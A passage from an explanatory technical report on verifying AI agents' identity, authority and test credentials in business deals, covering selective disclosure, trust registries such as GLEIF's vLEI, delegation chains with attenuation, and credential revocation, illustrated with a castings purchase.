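*SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026), a proposal from two Cisco engineers, uses simpler mathematics for Agent Cards. The issuer adds a random string, called a salt, to each claim, hashes the two together and signs the hashes. The holder reveals the claims it chooses along with their salts, and the verifier recomputes the hashes. Without the salt, a customer could discover a hidden approval limit by hashing every plausible value until one matched. This method works with ordinary signatures, but the holder can't prove anything about a claim without revealing it.

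Selective disclosure also lets a holder hide unfavourable facts. The sales agent could reveal that it leaked data in only 2 of 400 attempts but hide that the test excluded attached files. The purchasing agent should refuse any test result that comes without its scope, and the testing firm can make the scope impossible to hide. *SD Agent* already does this for some fields, including the issuer, the expiry date and the agent's name.

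### What still links one meeting to another

Other parties may still recognise an agent they have seen before, even if it hides some of its claims. Suppose the manufacturer is secretly developing a new valve, and its purchasing agent asks twelve foundries for quotes. If the agent shows every foundry the same DID, foundries that compare records will discover that all twelve requests came from one buyer.

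Nandakumar and Jennings describe presentations of their cards as unlinkable because the salts can differ. But each card displays the agent's public key and an identifier that must stay the same when the issuer replaces the card. New salts change the hashes but not the identifier, so two verifiers could match the cards immediately.

BBS+ does better because each proof looks different, even when it comes from the same credential. The benefit disappears if the agent then proves control of its usual DID, as the exchange above requires. The purchasing agent would need a separate DID for each foundry, and a way to prove that its credentials belong to the same holder without revealing the identifier they share. Even then, a foundry could identify the agent from an unusual combination of claims, an issuer with few customers, the agent's network address or the valve design itself.

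The manufacturer can reasonably stay hard to recognise while it collects quotes. But for an €80,000 order, each firm needs the other's legal name.

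## Choosing which issuers to accept

Before the purchasing agent relies on the sales agent's test result, it checks that the testing firm is on its list of accepted issuers. Without this check, the signature on the result would be no evidence of a real test, because a fraudster can invent a testing firm in a few minutes and sign a perfect score for their own agent.

The manufacturer therefore has to decide whose signatures to accept for which claims. For example, an insurer can confirm that a policy exists but has no special knowledge of whether an agent leaks drawings.

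```
claim                   accepted issuers
legal identity          company registers in the EU and the UK
confidentiality test    the testing firm; one of its competitors
insurance               insurers licensed in the EU
authority to sell       the company named in the legal identity
```

The registers, testers and insurers on this list are the purchasing agent's trust anchors, which means it accepts their keys without further proof. A manufacturer with ten suppliers can draw up such a list itself, but one that buys in sixty countries can't investigate every tester and insurer. It needs a trust registry, a published list of the issuers authorised to make each kind of claim. There are four main ways to organise one.

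| Arrangement | Who decides which issuers count | How a new issuer joins | What happens if it cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One root | The organisation at the top | It meets the root's published criteria | The root revokes its credential |
| Domain names and public logs | Whoever compiles the verifiers' list of certificate authorities | It persuades them to add it | Watchers find its false certificates, and the compilers drop it |
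| Federated trust zones | Each zone, and then each verifier | It joins a zone or starts one | Its zone expels it, or other zones stop recognising that zone |
| List on a ledger | Whoever can edit the list | An editor adds it | An editor removes it, and all its agents fail the next check |

### One root for legal identities

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) system is already a worldwide registry of organisations. It identifies companies and other legal entities by 20-character codes. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) runs the system, and public authorities from more than 50 jurisdictions oversee it. More than 3.4 million organisations have an LEI, according to GLEIF's chief executive (Kech, 2026, *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?*).

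The verifiable LEI (vLEI) adds a chain of signed credentials that starts with GLEIF. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper, proposes extending the chain to AI agents. In the castings deal it would work like this:

1. GLEIF signs a credential for a vLEI issuer that it has qualified.
2. That issuer signs a credential for the castings firm, containing the firm's LEI.
3. The issuer signs another for the firm's finance director, stating the director's official role.
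4. The director signs an Agent Mandate Credential for the sales agent. It lists what the agent may do, its transaction limits, the counterparties it may deal with and the dates on which the mandate starts and ends.

The purchasing agent needs only GLEIF's key in advance, because each credential certifies the key that signed the next one. The Agent Mandate Credential is still a proposal. GLEIF has not defined its fields, and payment companies have no standard interface for checking the chain.

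The chain would let the manufacturer trace the €80,000 offer to a named person at a named company, but it contains no evidence about how the agent behaves. For details such as the agent's configuration, GLEIF prefers that the firm using the agent sign the credential itself, with data from its cloud provider, rather than have the provider or an outside attestation service sign it. GLEIF's choice makes clear who is responsible for a false claim, but the castings firm would again be vouching for its own agent.

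Under its *vLEI Issuer Qualification Agreement* (2026), GLEIF must qualify every applicant that meets all the criteria. Issuers have to requalify every year, carry liability insurance and send GLEIF any audit report on their vLEI work. GLEIF can also audit them itself, and the issuer pays only if the audit finds problems.

If an issuer breaches one of its core duties, GLEIF can demand that it fix the problem within five business days and end the contract if it doesn't. GLEIF then revokes the issuer's credential, so the issuer can no longer sign, and its customers get a grace period to find another issuer. GLEIF's *Qualified vLEI Issuer Identifier Governance Framework and vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) gives conflicting limits for this period. The main text allows up to 90 days, while the technical definition requires at least 90, so only exactly 90 days satisfies both. The rules also require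 a credential to fail if any credential above it in the chain has been revoked, so developers need to know whether the grace period overrides that requirement.

The agreed damages are small, at one dollar for each credential the issuer had active in the past 12 months. An issuer with 5,000 credentials would owe GLEIF $5,000, and a manufacturer that lost a €24,000 deposit would get nothing under the contract. An issuer with many customers is probably deterred much more by the risk of losing its qualification.

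### Domain names and public logs

Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes a draft open specification that links an agent to a domain name. The castings firm could register its sales agent under a name such as `ans://v4.2.0.sales.castings.example`, which includes the agent's version. The purchasing agent would check that the registration is current and that the sales agent holds the right key.

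An operator needs little more than a domain name to join, which makes this the easiest of the four arrangements for a newcomer. But a fraudster can also join by registering a domain such as `best-castings.example`. The Agent Name Service establishes only an agent's identity and leaves permissions to each application.

Someone has to decide which certificate authorities to trust. On the web, browser makers maintain lists of the ones they trust, and a listed authority can normally issue certificates for any domain. A single compromised authority can therefore endanger every website.

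In July 2011, intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, created a false certificate for Google's websites. Whoever held it could pose as Google and read people's email. The security firm Fox-IT later counted 531 false certificates and found that about 300,000 Internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had probably encountered the Google one. DigiNotar discovered the break-in the same month it happened and revoked some of the certificates, but it missed the Google one and didn't warn the public. The fraud came to light about seven weeks after it began, when a user in Iran asked about a warning in Chrome, which had its own record of the keys Google used. Browser makers then removed DigiNotar from their lists, and the company was bankrupt within a month.

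Transparency logs, which became common on the web after this case, expose false certificates much sooner:

1. The issuer sends each certificate to a public log.
2. The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains, and signs it. Changing or deleting an old entry would change this final hash, so anyone who kept the earlier entries and hash could detect it.
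3. The operator returns a signed receipt, and verifiers refuse any certificate that comes without one.
4. Companies run software that searches the log for their own names and raises an alarm if it finds a certificate they never requested.

With such a log, browsers would have rejected the false DigiNotar certificate unless the intruders published it, and Google would probably have found a published one within a day or so. A dishonest log operator could still show Google one version of the log and users in Iran another, so the companies that watch a log also need to compare the final hashes they receive.

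A log is much less useful against false test results than against false certificates. Google can recognise a false Google certificate because it knows which ones it requested. But if the testing firm signs an undeserved pass for the sales agent, the castings firm has no reason to complain, and nobody else can tell from the log entry that the pass is undeserved. The log would still prevent the testing firm from backdating a result or hiding which agents it has passed. If several of those agents later leaked drawings, verifiers could look up the firm's record and stop accepting its signature.

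Issuers in the vLEI system must report each company and officer credential to GLEIF, which publishes the credential's contents on the company's LEI page. The castings firm could watch its page for credentials it never requested. But a corrupt issuer wouldn't report a false credential, so watching the page protects the firm only if verifiers also refuse credentials that aren't on it.

### Trust zones with their own rules

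Raskar and colleagues don't expect a single authority to suit every agent in NANDA, their proposed directory. A company, industry or region could run its own trust zone, with its own rules for issuing and revoking credentials. Zones could recognise each other by signing each other's keys, which is called cross-signing. A verifier could add its own conditions, such as accepting only certain issuers or requiring at least two independent audits.

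Local knowledge helps in choosing issuers. An association of European foundries, for example, probably knows more than a worldwide body about who can test a castings agent. A new testing firm could apply to the association's zone, or start its own zone and persuade others to recognise it.

Cross-signing can extend trust further than intended. Suppose the foundry zone recognises a freight zone, which recognises a third zone that certifies anyone who pays. If the purchasing agent's software follows these links automatically, it will accept confidentiality tests from the third zone. The manufacturer should limit how many links its software follows and accept the freight zone only for claims about freight. Raskar and colleagues leave the procedures for revocation and disputes to future work, so it is unclear what would happen if a whole zone cheated.

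### When a second audit helps

Suppose each of two auditors wrongly passes 10% of bad agents. If their errors are independent, only 1% of bad agents (10% × 10%) pass both audits. Out of 1,000 bad agents, a verifier that requires both certificates would accept 10, while one that requires only one particular auditor's certificate would accept 100. But if the auditors use the same method, the second may miss the same 100 agents as the first, and a verifier that requires both certificates would accept them all.

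Most cases will fall somewhere in between. Let *p* be the share of bad agents that each auditor wrongly passes, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). The share that passes both is

***p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)**

With *p* = 10% and ρ = 0.5, this is 5.5%, so half of the benefit of the second audit is gone.

A verifier can learn very little about ρ from the names on two certificates, because even competing auditors may license the same collection of attacks or use the same language model to write new ones. An accreditation board that tests auditors with deliberately leaky agents could measure the overlap by sending both auditors the same agents.

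A second audit also costs money and rejects more safe agents. If each auditor wrongly fails 5% of safe agents, about 90% pass two independent audits. The manufacturer could instead name three auditors, have all three test the agent and require two passes. If the auditors' errors are independent, about 99% of safe agents and 2.8% of unsafe ones would pass under this rule.

An operator shouldn't be able to choose its auditors after seeing their results. If it took a bad agent to ten independent auditors, it would have a 26% chance of collecting at least two passes, and it could throw away the failures. Auditors could prevent this by publicly logging every test before they begin it, so that a verifier can also see the tests the operator doesn't mention.

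### A list of issuers on a ledger

Li, Cai and Bai (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Participation Governance for Verifiable AI Agents in Open Digital Twin Ecosystems*, put the list of issuers on a blockchain, which is a kind of shared ledger. Their example is a medical network with agents from a clinic, a maker of wearable devices and a "digital twin", a computer model of a patient. A program on the ledger, called AgentRegistry, keeps the list of authorised issuers and a record for each agent. In simplified form, it works like this:

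```
authorised_issuers = { hospital: yes, device_maker: yes }

register(agent, capability_hash, policy_hash, expiry):
    if caller is not in authorised_issuers: STOP
    agents[agent] = { capability_hash, policy_hash, expiry,
                      issuer: caller, status: "active" }

verify(agent):
    return agents[agent].status is "active"
       and agents[agent].expiry has not passed
       and agents[agent].issuer is still authorised
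```

The last line makes it easy to remove a dishonest issuer. Once somebody deletes the hospital from the list, every agent the hospital registered fails its next check.

The published code does not show who can add or delete issuers. Whoever holds that power is in much the same position as GLEIF at the top of its hierarchy, even if thousands of computers keep copies of the ledger.

The `register` function also replaces an agent's existing record without checking who created it. A corrupt device maker could overwrite the hospital's record or re-register an agent that the hospital had revoked. The list stores only whether each issuer is accepted, so the device maker could also register an agent for diagnosing heart disease. A safer version would store which claims each issuer may make and let only the original issuer change a record.

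Li and colleagues tested their system against 11 kinds of attack, including expired credentials and agents whose issuer was no longer authorised, and it rejected all of them. None involved an issuer that cheated while still on the list. They tested the system only on a local network with up to 50 agents, so the results are weak evidence of how a large group of rival companies would manage the list.

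### Removing an issuer without disabling its customers

Removing an issuer also affects honest operators. If the testing firm had certified 300 agents and one employee took a bribe, deleting the firm from a ledger would disable all 300. Removing DigiNotar raised the same problem because Dutch government services used its certificates. At the government's request, Microsoft waited a week before sending users in the Netherlands the update that blocked the certificates.

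GLEIF's grace period gives customers time to move to another issuer, but for up to three months verifiers may be relying on an issuer that GLEIF has found unfit. If the date of the misconduct is known, it is better to keep accepting credentials issued before that date and refuse later ones. Google did something similar in 2024, when Chrome stopped accepting new certificates from the certificate authority Entrust but continued to accept older ones. The dates have to come from a transparency log because a dishonest issuer can put any date on its own credentials.

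### The state of standards in late 2026

None of these arrangements is a finished standard for agents. The LEI is an international standard and the vLEI is in use, but GLEIF's extension to agents is a proposal, and the Agent Name Service's specifications are drafts.

KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System), a specification for identifying agents and delegating authority to them, is at a similar stage. According to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026), the identity-checking company Vouched donated the specification in March. The foundation, an industry group, renamed it in April and formed a task force to refine it and build prototypes. An organisation can start at level 1 with its existing login identifiers. Level 2 requires DIDs, credentials for delegation and support for revocation, and level 3 adds audit records that nobody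 can alter.

The Decentralized Identity Foundation promises verification between organisations "without requiring prior coordination". Organisations can check signatures this way, but with KYA-OS the manufacturer still has to decide which issuers to accept.

Other proposals are individual drafts at the IETF. Anyone can post one, the IETF does not endorse it, and it expires after six months unless someone renews it. For example, *AGTP Binding to the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI and vLEI)* (Hood, 2026) connects an agent protocol called AGTP to GLEIF's system. The current version, posted on 30 October 2026, expires on 3 May 2027. Its intended status is "Informational", so it would not become an Internet standard even if the IETF published it. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues isn't a standard yet either, although a working group has adopted it. A buyer should therefore give little weight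 to a vendor's claim that its product "follows an IETF draft".

### Small operators, concentrated power and surveillance

A network that insists on credentials may exclude small operators. Individuals can get an LEI only if they act in a business capacity, so a hobbyist's agent could not join a network that requires a vLEI. Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance* reports that GLEIF argues its credentials help small firms, because a firm can reuse them instead of proving its identity again to each bank in each country. This is plausible for firms that already have to go through such checks, but not for those that never needed them.

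Audits are likely to be a bigger obstacle than identity. A foundry that sells €2,000 worth of castings a month can't pay for two audits of its sales agent. The manufacturer can still buy from the foundry at lower risk by sending no confidential drawings and paying only after delivery, and it may then need no more than the foundry's legal name.

Concentration of power is harder to avoid. Raskar and colleagues warn against "exclusionary gatekeeping" but leave open how to pay for a registry without encouraging it. GLEIF has some safeguards, since it doesn't set issuers' fees, customers can switch issuers, and a rejected issuer can appeal. But it can change the issuers' contract without their agreement in response to market, technical or legal developments, after a 30-day comment period.

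GLEIF also lists itself among the organisations that could run the "policy engine", the software that decides whether each payment goes ahead. It describes this as a neutral option that would avoid tying companies to one bank or payment network, but it doesn't recommend one operator for every use. An organisation that controlled both identification and payment approval could cut a firm off from both at once, so it seems wiser to keep the roles separate.

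Power can also concentrate without a formal root. A few browser makers decide which certificate authorities their browsers trust, and the makers of popular agent toolkits could gain similar influence if most users keep the default list of issuers. Large verifiers also have a speed advantage. GLEIF estimates that checking a chain of four credentials takes about a millisecond if the verifier already has recent copies of the keys and revocation records, but several seconds if it has to fetch them all. A cloud company that checks agents for thousands of customers will have those copies more often than a small manufacturer.

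Registries also collect information about the people and companies in them. GLEIF publishes the contents of officers' credentials, and anyone may reuse them for any purpose. GLEIF points out that they contain only publicly available data, but collecting it in one place makes it easier for a thief to find the people whose keys can commit a company to a deal. A company can reduce this risk by giving the employee who authorises its agents an "engagement context role" credential, which the publication rule doesn't cover.

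Public logs can also reveal plans. Competitors could learn what the manufacturer is working on from an agent name like `valve-project-buyer`. Giving the agent a bland name is a simpler solution than logging only a hash of the name. With hashes, the manufacturer could no longer search the log for false credentials under names it had never used.

Checking issuers can be just as revealing. If the purchasing agent asks a central registry about every supplier it meets, the registry's owner learns whom the manufacturer is negotiating with. The manufacturer can avoid this by regularly downloading the whole list of issuers. For agents registered with the Agent Name Service, it can also use the project's offline software to check a log receipt without telling the log's operator which supplier it is considering.

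## Checking agents that act for other agents

The sales agent, not the purchasing agent, chose the freight agent. The freight agent will learn the factory's address, its receiving hours and the value of the load, which is most of what a thief would need to steal the castings on delivery day.

The sales agent's credentials contain almost no information about the freight agent. The testing firm attacked release 4.2 of the sales agent, not a freight company's software, and the castings firm authorised only orders and deposits. An agent that keeps drawings confidential may still choose freight companies badly. If the purchasing agent accepts any agent the sales agent recommends, it may end up accepting any agent the freight agent recommends too, and so on. If each agent has a 95% chance of picking a careful partner, the chance that five independent choices all produce careful partners is about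 77%.

How to check the freight agent depends on whose authority it is using. If it acts for the castings firm, with permissions that the sales agent passed on, the purchasing agent has to trace those permissions back to the castings firm. If it acts for the freight company, the purchasing agent needs credentials from the freight company.

### Delegation that others can verify

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed a way to trace an agent's permissions back to a person. With authenticated delegation, a third party can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted what the agent is doing. The proposal extends OpenID Connect, a widely used login standard, and uses three signed files called tokens:

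- The user's ID token, signed by the service that runs the login, identifies the sales manager.
- The agent ID token identifies the sales agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
- The delegation token, signed by the sales manager, lists what the agent may do and until when. It also contains references to the other two tokens, such as their hashes, so nobody can attach the manager's permission to a different agent.

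One drawback is that the login service can see which other services the agent visits. South and colleagues note that verifiable credentials would reduce this problem.

One proposal lets an agent describe its limits in ordinary language when it passes work to another agent. For example, a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data. The accounting agent replies with an exact version of the limits, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset, and either the user or the project-management agent approves it. The exact version is easy to audit, but a language model has to write it, and no person checks the translation if the project-management agent approves it.

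*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposed a further extension that represents and validates whole chains of delegation. But in April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed protocol that could prove which person had authorised an action three or four steps down a chain.

### Authority that can only shrink

A chain of delegations needs a rule to stop agents from granting permissions they don't have. The usual rule is attenuation, which means that authority may shrink at each step but never grow. In Zhou's system, a verifier compares each agent's certificate with the one directly above it and accepts the lower one only if

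- its access is no more sensitive, on the scale from T0 (most sensitive) to T3,
- it allows strictly fewer further levels of agents,
- every model it allows is also on the list above, and
- its limit on the rate of requests is no higher.

Suppose T1 access covers the castings firm's payment account and T2 covers its order records. The sales agent creates a dispatch agent, which creates a booking agent to arrange transport.

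| Delegation | Most sensitive access | Further levels | Models | Requests per hour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castings firm to sales agent | T1 | 2 | A, B, C | 600 | Accepted |
| Sales agent to dispatch agent | T2 | 1 | A, B | 200 | Accepted |
| Dispatch agent to booking agent | T1 | 0 | B | 50 | Refused |

The verifier refuses the booking agent's certificate because the dispatch agent has no access to the payment account and so can't grant it, even though the sales agent has access. The sales agent could certify the booking agent directly, or it could keep control of the account and pay the freight company when asked.

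The dispatch agent can't get around the rule by raising its own limits, because the sales agent signed them. The strict rule on levels ensures that every chain ends. A certificate that allows two further levels can have at most two agents below it in any one chain.

Lower tier numbers mean more sensitive access, so code that only checked whether 1 is less than 2 would wrongly accept the booking agent's certificate.

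### One agent that nobody can check

Attenuation limits what each agent may do, but a verifier may also want to know whether the agents ran the models they declared. Zhou's Chain Verifiability Theorem applies to a chain of agents that starts with a person. If one agent before the last makes no commitment to reproducible output, nobody can check it by replaying its inputs. Nobody can then verify that any later agent's output comes from a legitimate computation that began with the person, even if every later agent is fully reproducible.

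Suppose the sales agent tells the dispatch agent that a load is worth €80,000. The dispatch agent, which nobody can replay, tells the booking agent that the load is worth €8,000, and the booking agent buys €8,000 of cargo insurance. An auditor who replays the booking agent's input gets the same purchase, so the booking agent passes. The dispatch agent's signature is also valid. But the auditor can't tell whether the dispatch agent's declared model wrote €8,000 or somebody substituted another model. The same problem affects the next agent, which receives the booking agent's output, and every agent after it.

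The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions, and it covers only where a result came from. The purchasing agent could still notice the error by comparing the insured value with its own order. A result can also be correct even if the chain that produced it can't be traced.

A missing record has a similar effect, because replay requires the agent's signed input. If nobody recorded the message from the sales agent to the dispatch agent, the auditor can't replay the dispatch agent even if its model is perfectly reproducible.

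Zhou draws three pieces of advice from the theorem:

1. Use models with highly repeatable output in the middle of a chain, and put less repeatable ones at the end. Zhou would put Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 in the middle, and Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3 at the end.
2. If an agent in the middle can't be replayed, add a checkpoint after it, such as approval by a person, hardware attestation or a second run of the same task.
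3. Record the break in the chain and give later agents less access.

The advice about checkpoints seems the most useful. A sales manager who compares the dispatch agent's message with the order gives the booking agent a reliable starting point again. The advice about where to put models is weaker, because the last agent in a chain is often the one that pays the deposit or releases the address. Repeatability also doesn't ensure good judgement, because a highly repeatable model that obeys a malicious message will obey it again in the replay and pass.

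The theorem also treats each agent as either verifiable or not, but replay leaves some doubt about every agent. If three agents in a row could each deviate on 3% of requests without detection, they could affect up to 9% of the final results.

### Two proposals from 2026

*Digital Identity for Agentic Systems* (Madhira, 2026) proposes a standard for permissions that different firms' software would interpret the same way. In one of its two hypothetical business cases, an insurer authorises its agent to settle certain car claims for between $500 and $5,000 on a particular day. A repair shop's software checks the agent's credential before accepting an offer, so it accepts $3,200 but refuses $7,500.

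To make such decisions consistent, the standard has only four basic kinds of limit: numbers, time windows, lists and text patterns. Each has its own attenuation rule. For example, a delegate's spending ceiling can't be higher than its delegator's, and its time window must fall within the delegator's. A delegate must also keep every limit it inherits, since dropping one would widen its authority. The software refuses a request if it doesn't recognise a kind of limit or lacks the information to check a limit.

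In the other case, from aerospace, an agent follows a part through several suppliers and collects its test and material certificates. The agent's credential limits which documents it may show, to whom and how many at once. Relying on signed documents passed along a chain of agents is much safer than extending trust from one agent to the next. The pump manufacturer can check a laboratory's signature on a material certificate no matter how many agents have passed it on, but any of those agents could have left out an unfavourable certificate.

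Although the standard has rules for delegation, Madhira advises against delegating authority between firms. A chain of signatures shows where the authority came from, but not who controlled the software that used it. A break-in at one firm could also expose authority that another firm had granted. Madhira would rather have each firm authorise its own agent and let the agents request services from one another.

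This seems the right approach for the freight agent. The freight company knows its own software and insurance, so it should sign the agent's credential. The castings firm would sign only a statement that it has booked the freight company for this load. The purchasing agent could then check the freight agent directly, as it checked the sales agent, before giving it the factory's address.

Trujillo (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance*, deals with agents that create other agents. This individual IETF draft, with an expiry date in November 2026, has a certificate authority sign a template for each type of agent. The template lists the agent's permissions, its maximum lifetime and the types of agent it may create. Before the dispatch agent could create a booking agent, software would check that

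1. the dispatch agent's certificate lists the booking template,
2. the registry still lists that template and nobody has revoked it,
3. the booking agent's permissions fall within the dispatch agent's, and
4. the dispatch agent hasn't reached its maximum number of active child agents.

The new agent's certificate names the agent that created it, and a log records every attempt, including refusals. An investigator could follow these records from the booking agent back to the castings firm. They would show who created the agent and with what permissions, but not what instructions it received.

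| | Madhira | Trujillo |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Consistent decisions about permissions | A record of which agent created which |
| What the issuer signs | An agent's permissions and detailed limits | A template for a type of agent |
| Dealings between firms | Each firm authorises its own agent | One firm may let another create agents from its template, under a signed grant |
| Example of a limit | Settle claims of up to $5,000 | Read data; create up to five agents |

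A firm could use Trujillo's records internally and Madhira's credentials when its agents deal with outsiders, but both proposals need corrections first. Trujillo requires a child's permissions to be a "strict subset" of its parent's, but gives an example in which the two are equal. Under the strict rule, an agent with only one permission could not create a useful helper. Madhira's procedure for checking chains requires the verifier to list every delegating agent as a trusted issuer, which removes much of the benefit of a chain. Madhira leaves a working implementation and practical tests to future work.

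### When two firms read the same limit differently

The €24,000 deposit just meets the sales agent's 30% limit if the limit applies to the full €80,000 quote. But if the quote includes 20% value-added tax and the castings firm meant 30% of the price before tax, which is about €66,667, the largest permitted deposit is €20,000. The purchasing agent's software uses the total price, so in that case it would wrongly accept the request.

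Madhira proposes that firms share a core vocabulary, add terms for each industry, and publish how their own field names correspond to the shared ones. The software would refuse a request if a correspondence was missing or matched a number with a word. In this case, both fields contain an amount in euros, so the check would pass. The core vocabulary defines an amount only as the value or quantity involved in the current action, without mentioning tax. An industry vocabulary could specify whether the amount includes tax, if the people writing it thought to do so.

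Attenuation has the same problem. Otsuka and colleagues point out that without shared terms, a service can't automatically check whether one permission is narrower than another.

### When permitted actions add up to a forbidden result

The sales agent is allowed to accept orders of up to €100,000 each. Ten such orders in one afternoon could commit the castings firm to €1 million of work it can't deliver. The sales agent could also create five helpers with the same limit, and each would satisfy the attenuation rule.

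As an optional extension, Madhira suggests limiting the total. The customer's software checks a shared counter before accepting a deal and refuses if the counter is unavailable. Alternatively, the firm can divide its budget in advance. If it split €100,000 a day among five helpers, they could work without a shared counter, but none could accept the €80,000 order.

Combined information is harder to control. The freight agent may know the delivery address and time, while an insurer's agent knows the load's contents and value. Zhou's verifier evaluates each agent's certificate separately, so the two agents can't combine their permissions to open a more sensitive file. They can still tell each other what they have learned. Zhou leaves that problem to other methods, such as tracking where data goes. The manufacturer can reduce the risk by telling the freight agent the delivery time but asking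 the castings firm to give the load's value only to the insurer.

### Who is liable

The law already has rules for people who act for others. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an agent's promise can bind a company if an outsider reasonably believed the agent had permission to make it. South and colleagues also discuss a case in which Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its website chatbot. The airline lost because the chatbot was part of its service.

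It is uncertain how these rules will apply to autonomous agents, especially when several firms' agents contribute to a loss. Signed limits could also work against the customer. If the manufacturer's purchasing agent had a credential showing that the sales agent could take deposits of at most 30%, and paid 50% anyway, the manufacturer would probably struggle to argue that it reasonably believed the sales agent had permission to take more.

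As a starting point, Madhira suggests holding the firm that issued an agent's authority responsible for a stolen key, and the firm that received a request responsible for skipping a required check. But Madhira leaves the legal question to contracts and regulation. The manufacturer's purchase contract should therefore make the castings firm liable for the companies it hires. Otherwise, if somebody leaks the factory's address, the manufacturer may have to work out from logs which firm's agent did it. Otsuka and colleagues note that no standard requires these logs to be consistent or even in compatible formats.

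## Revoking a credential and making the revocation take effect

The testing firm's credential for the sales agent is valid until 14 March 2027, but several events could make it or another credential in the deal unsafe to rely on before then.

| Event | Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the sales agent's key | The castings firm | Replace it, using the administrative key |
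| The agent gets a new model or tool | The castings firm; any verifier that notices | Stop relying on the old test and get a new one |
| The agent fails a retest | The testing firm | Revoke the test credential |
| A customer reports a leaked drawing | The testing firm or the castings firm | Suspend its own credential and investigate |
| The castings firm goes out of business | The company register | Revoke the firm's legal identity credential |
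| An intruder gets the testing firm's key | Whoever runs the trust registry | Stop accepting credentials signed since the break-in |
| Researchers find a flaw in a secure processor | The chip manufacturer | Withdraw approval of the affected version |

Replacing a stolen key leaves both of the sales agent's credentials usable, because they refer to its DID and not to a particular key. But the thief can still deceive any verifier that has an old copy of the DID document.

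If the castings firm closes, there may be nobody left to revoke its selling agent's authority, and that agent could go on taking deposits until its prepaid server time runs out. The purchasing agent should therefore check the firm's legal identity as well as its signature.

A chip flaw can invalidate a credential even though the agent hasn't changed. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a system that runs audits inside a secure processor. If the manufacturer withdraws approval of that processor's version, the audit certificate stops passing verification, and the auditor has to repeat the audit on a repaired machine.

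Chan and colleagues leave open when an issuer should revoke a certificate. An issuer can settle much of this in advance by listing the events that will lead it to revoke each credential.

### Suspension, notice and appeal

*Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025), the W3C standard for publishing a credential's status, distinguishes suspension, which an issuer can reverse, from revocation, which is permanent.

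Suppose a customer complains that the sales agent showed it somebody else's drawing. The complaint might be true, or a rival foundry might have invented it. The testing firm should immediately suspend the credential and send the castings firm the evidence, because giving notice first would let a dishonest operator rush through a few more deals. The castings firm might then have five business days to reply before the testing firm lifts the suspension or revokes the credential.

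The castings firm should be able to appeal to somebody other than the testing firm, such as an accreditation board. If it wins the appeal after its credential has been revoked, it needs a new one, because the W3C standard doesn't allow a revoked credential to be restored. The standard also has no procedure for notice or appeal, and Chan and colleagues list recourse for mistaken certificates as an open question, so the contract between issuer and operator should include rights to notice and appeal.

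The public status should probably omit the reason for revocation. The W3C format allows custom messages, but Longley and colleagues warn that detailed messages can expose information about the holder. A label such as "leaked customer data" could ruin the castings firm before anyone has investigated.

### How a verifier finds out

| Method | What the verifier does | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
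| Short lifetime | Waits for the credential to expire | Needs no status service | The issuer must constantly issue new credentials |
| Revocation list | Downloads a signed list of withdrawn credentials | One download covers all of an issuer's credentials | The list grows with each revocation and is always slightly old |
| Live query | Asks the issuer about one credential | Gives the latest status | The issuer learns who is dealing with whom |
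| Bitstring Status List | Downloads a list and reads one bit | Small files, better privacy | The list is always slightly old |
| Ledger | Reads a shared record | All verifiers can see the same record | Each change waits for the next block |
| Changed hash | Compares the agent's tools with the signed manifest hash | Needs no message from the issuer | Misses stolen keys, leaks and failed tests |

The Bitstring Status List uses one bit per credential:

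1. When the testing firm issues the credential, it picks a random unused position in a long row of zeros, say 48,213. The credential contains this position and the list's address.
2. To revoke the credential, the firm changes bit 48,213 to 1. It then compresses the row, signs it and publishes it.
3. The purchasing agent downloads the whole list, checks the signature and expands the row.
4. It reads bit 48,213. A 0 means the testing firm has not revoked the credential, and a 1 means it has.

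The row must have at least 131,072 bits, or 16 kilobytes. If only a handful of the bits are 1, the row compresses to a few hundred bytes. The minimum length protects privacy because the testing firm can see that somebody downloaded the list but not which of up to 131,072 credentials they wanted to check.

But if the testing firm has certified only 300 agents, the manufacturer's interest is hidden among at most 300 credentials, however long the row is. A dishonest issuer could also create a separate list for each credential. A mailing-list message from Hardman quotes a June 2025 exchange about another weakness. If the credentials on a list have very different expiry dates, the group shrinks over time. Sporny, one of the standard's authors, agreed that its privacy advice didn't cover this.

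Small issuers could share a status list, because the standard lets one organisation sign a credential and another sign its status. The second organisation can then stop the agent from trading, so both the operator and the verifier have to trust that organisation.

Like a DID, a credential's position in the status list lets verifiers who compare records recognise the same agent. A former customer can also keep checking the credential's revocation bit long after the deal. Longley and colleagues suggest reissuing credentials every few months with new positions, which ends long-term monitoring.

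On a ledger, the delay before a revocation takes effect depends on how often the network adds a block. Li and colleagues' program checks an agent's status whenever the agent requests a role or adds an entry to the shared log, so a revocation takes effect after at most one new block plus the wait for the agent's next transaction. Blocks take about 12 seconds on Ethereum and two on Polygon. Frequent logging is expensive. In a session with three agents, 30 log entries accounted for 89.5% of the computing fees.

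### When the status service is unreachable

The W3C procedure returns an error if the verifier can't download the status list, but the verifier still has to decide whether to accept the credential. If it accepts, a thief with the sales agent's key can keep using the credential by taking the status service offline. If it refuses, the same attack also blocks legitimate trades.

*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) recommends refusing actions with serious consequences when fresh status is unavailable. It also sets a maximum age for saved copies and numbers each update, so that a verifier can tell an old list from a new one. The purchasing agent could use rules like these:

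| Action | Oldest status it accepts | If it has nothing newer |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a quote | 24 hours | Continue |
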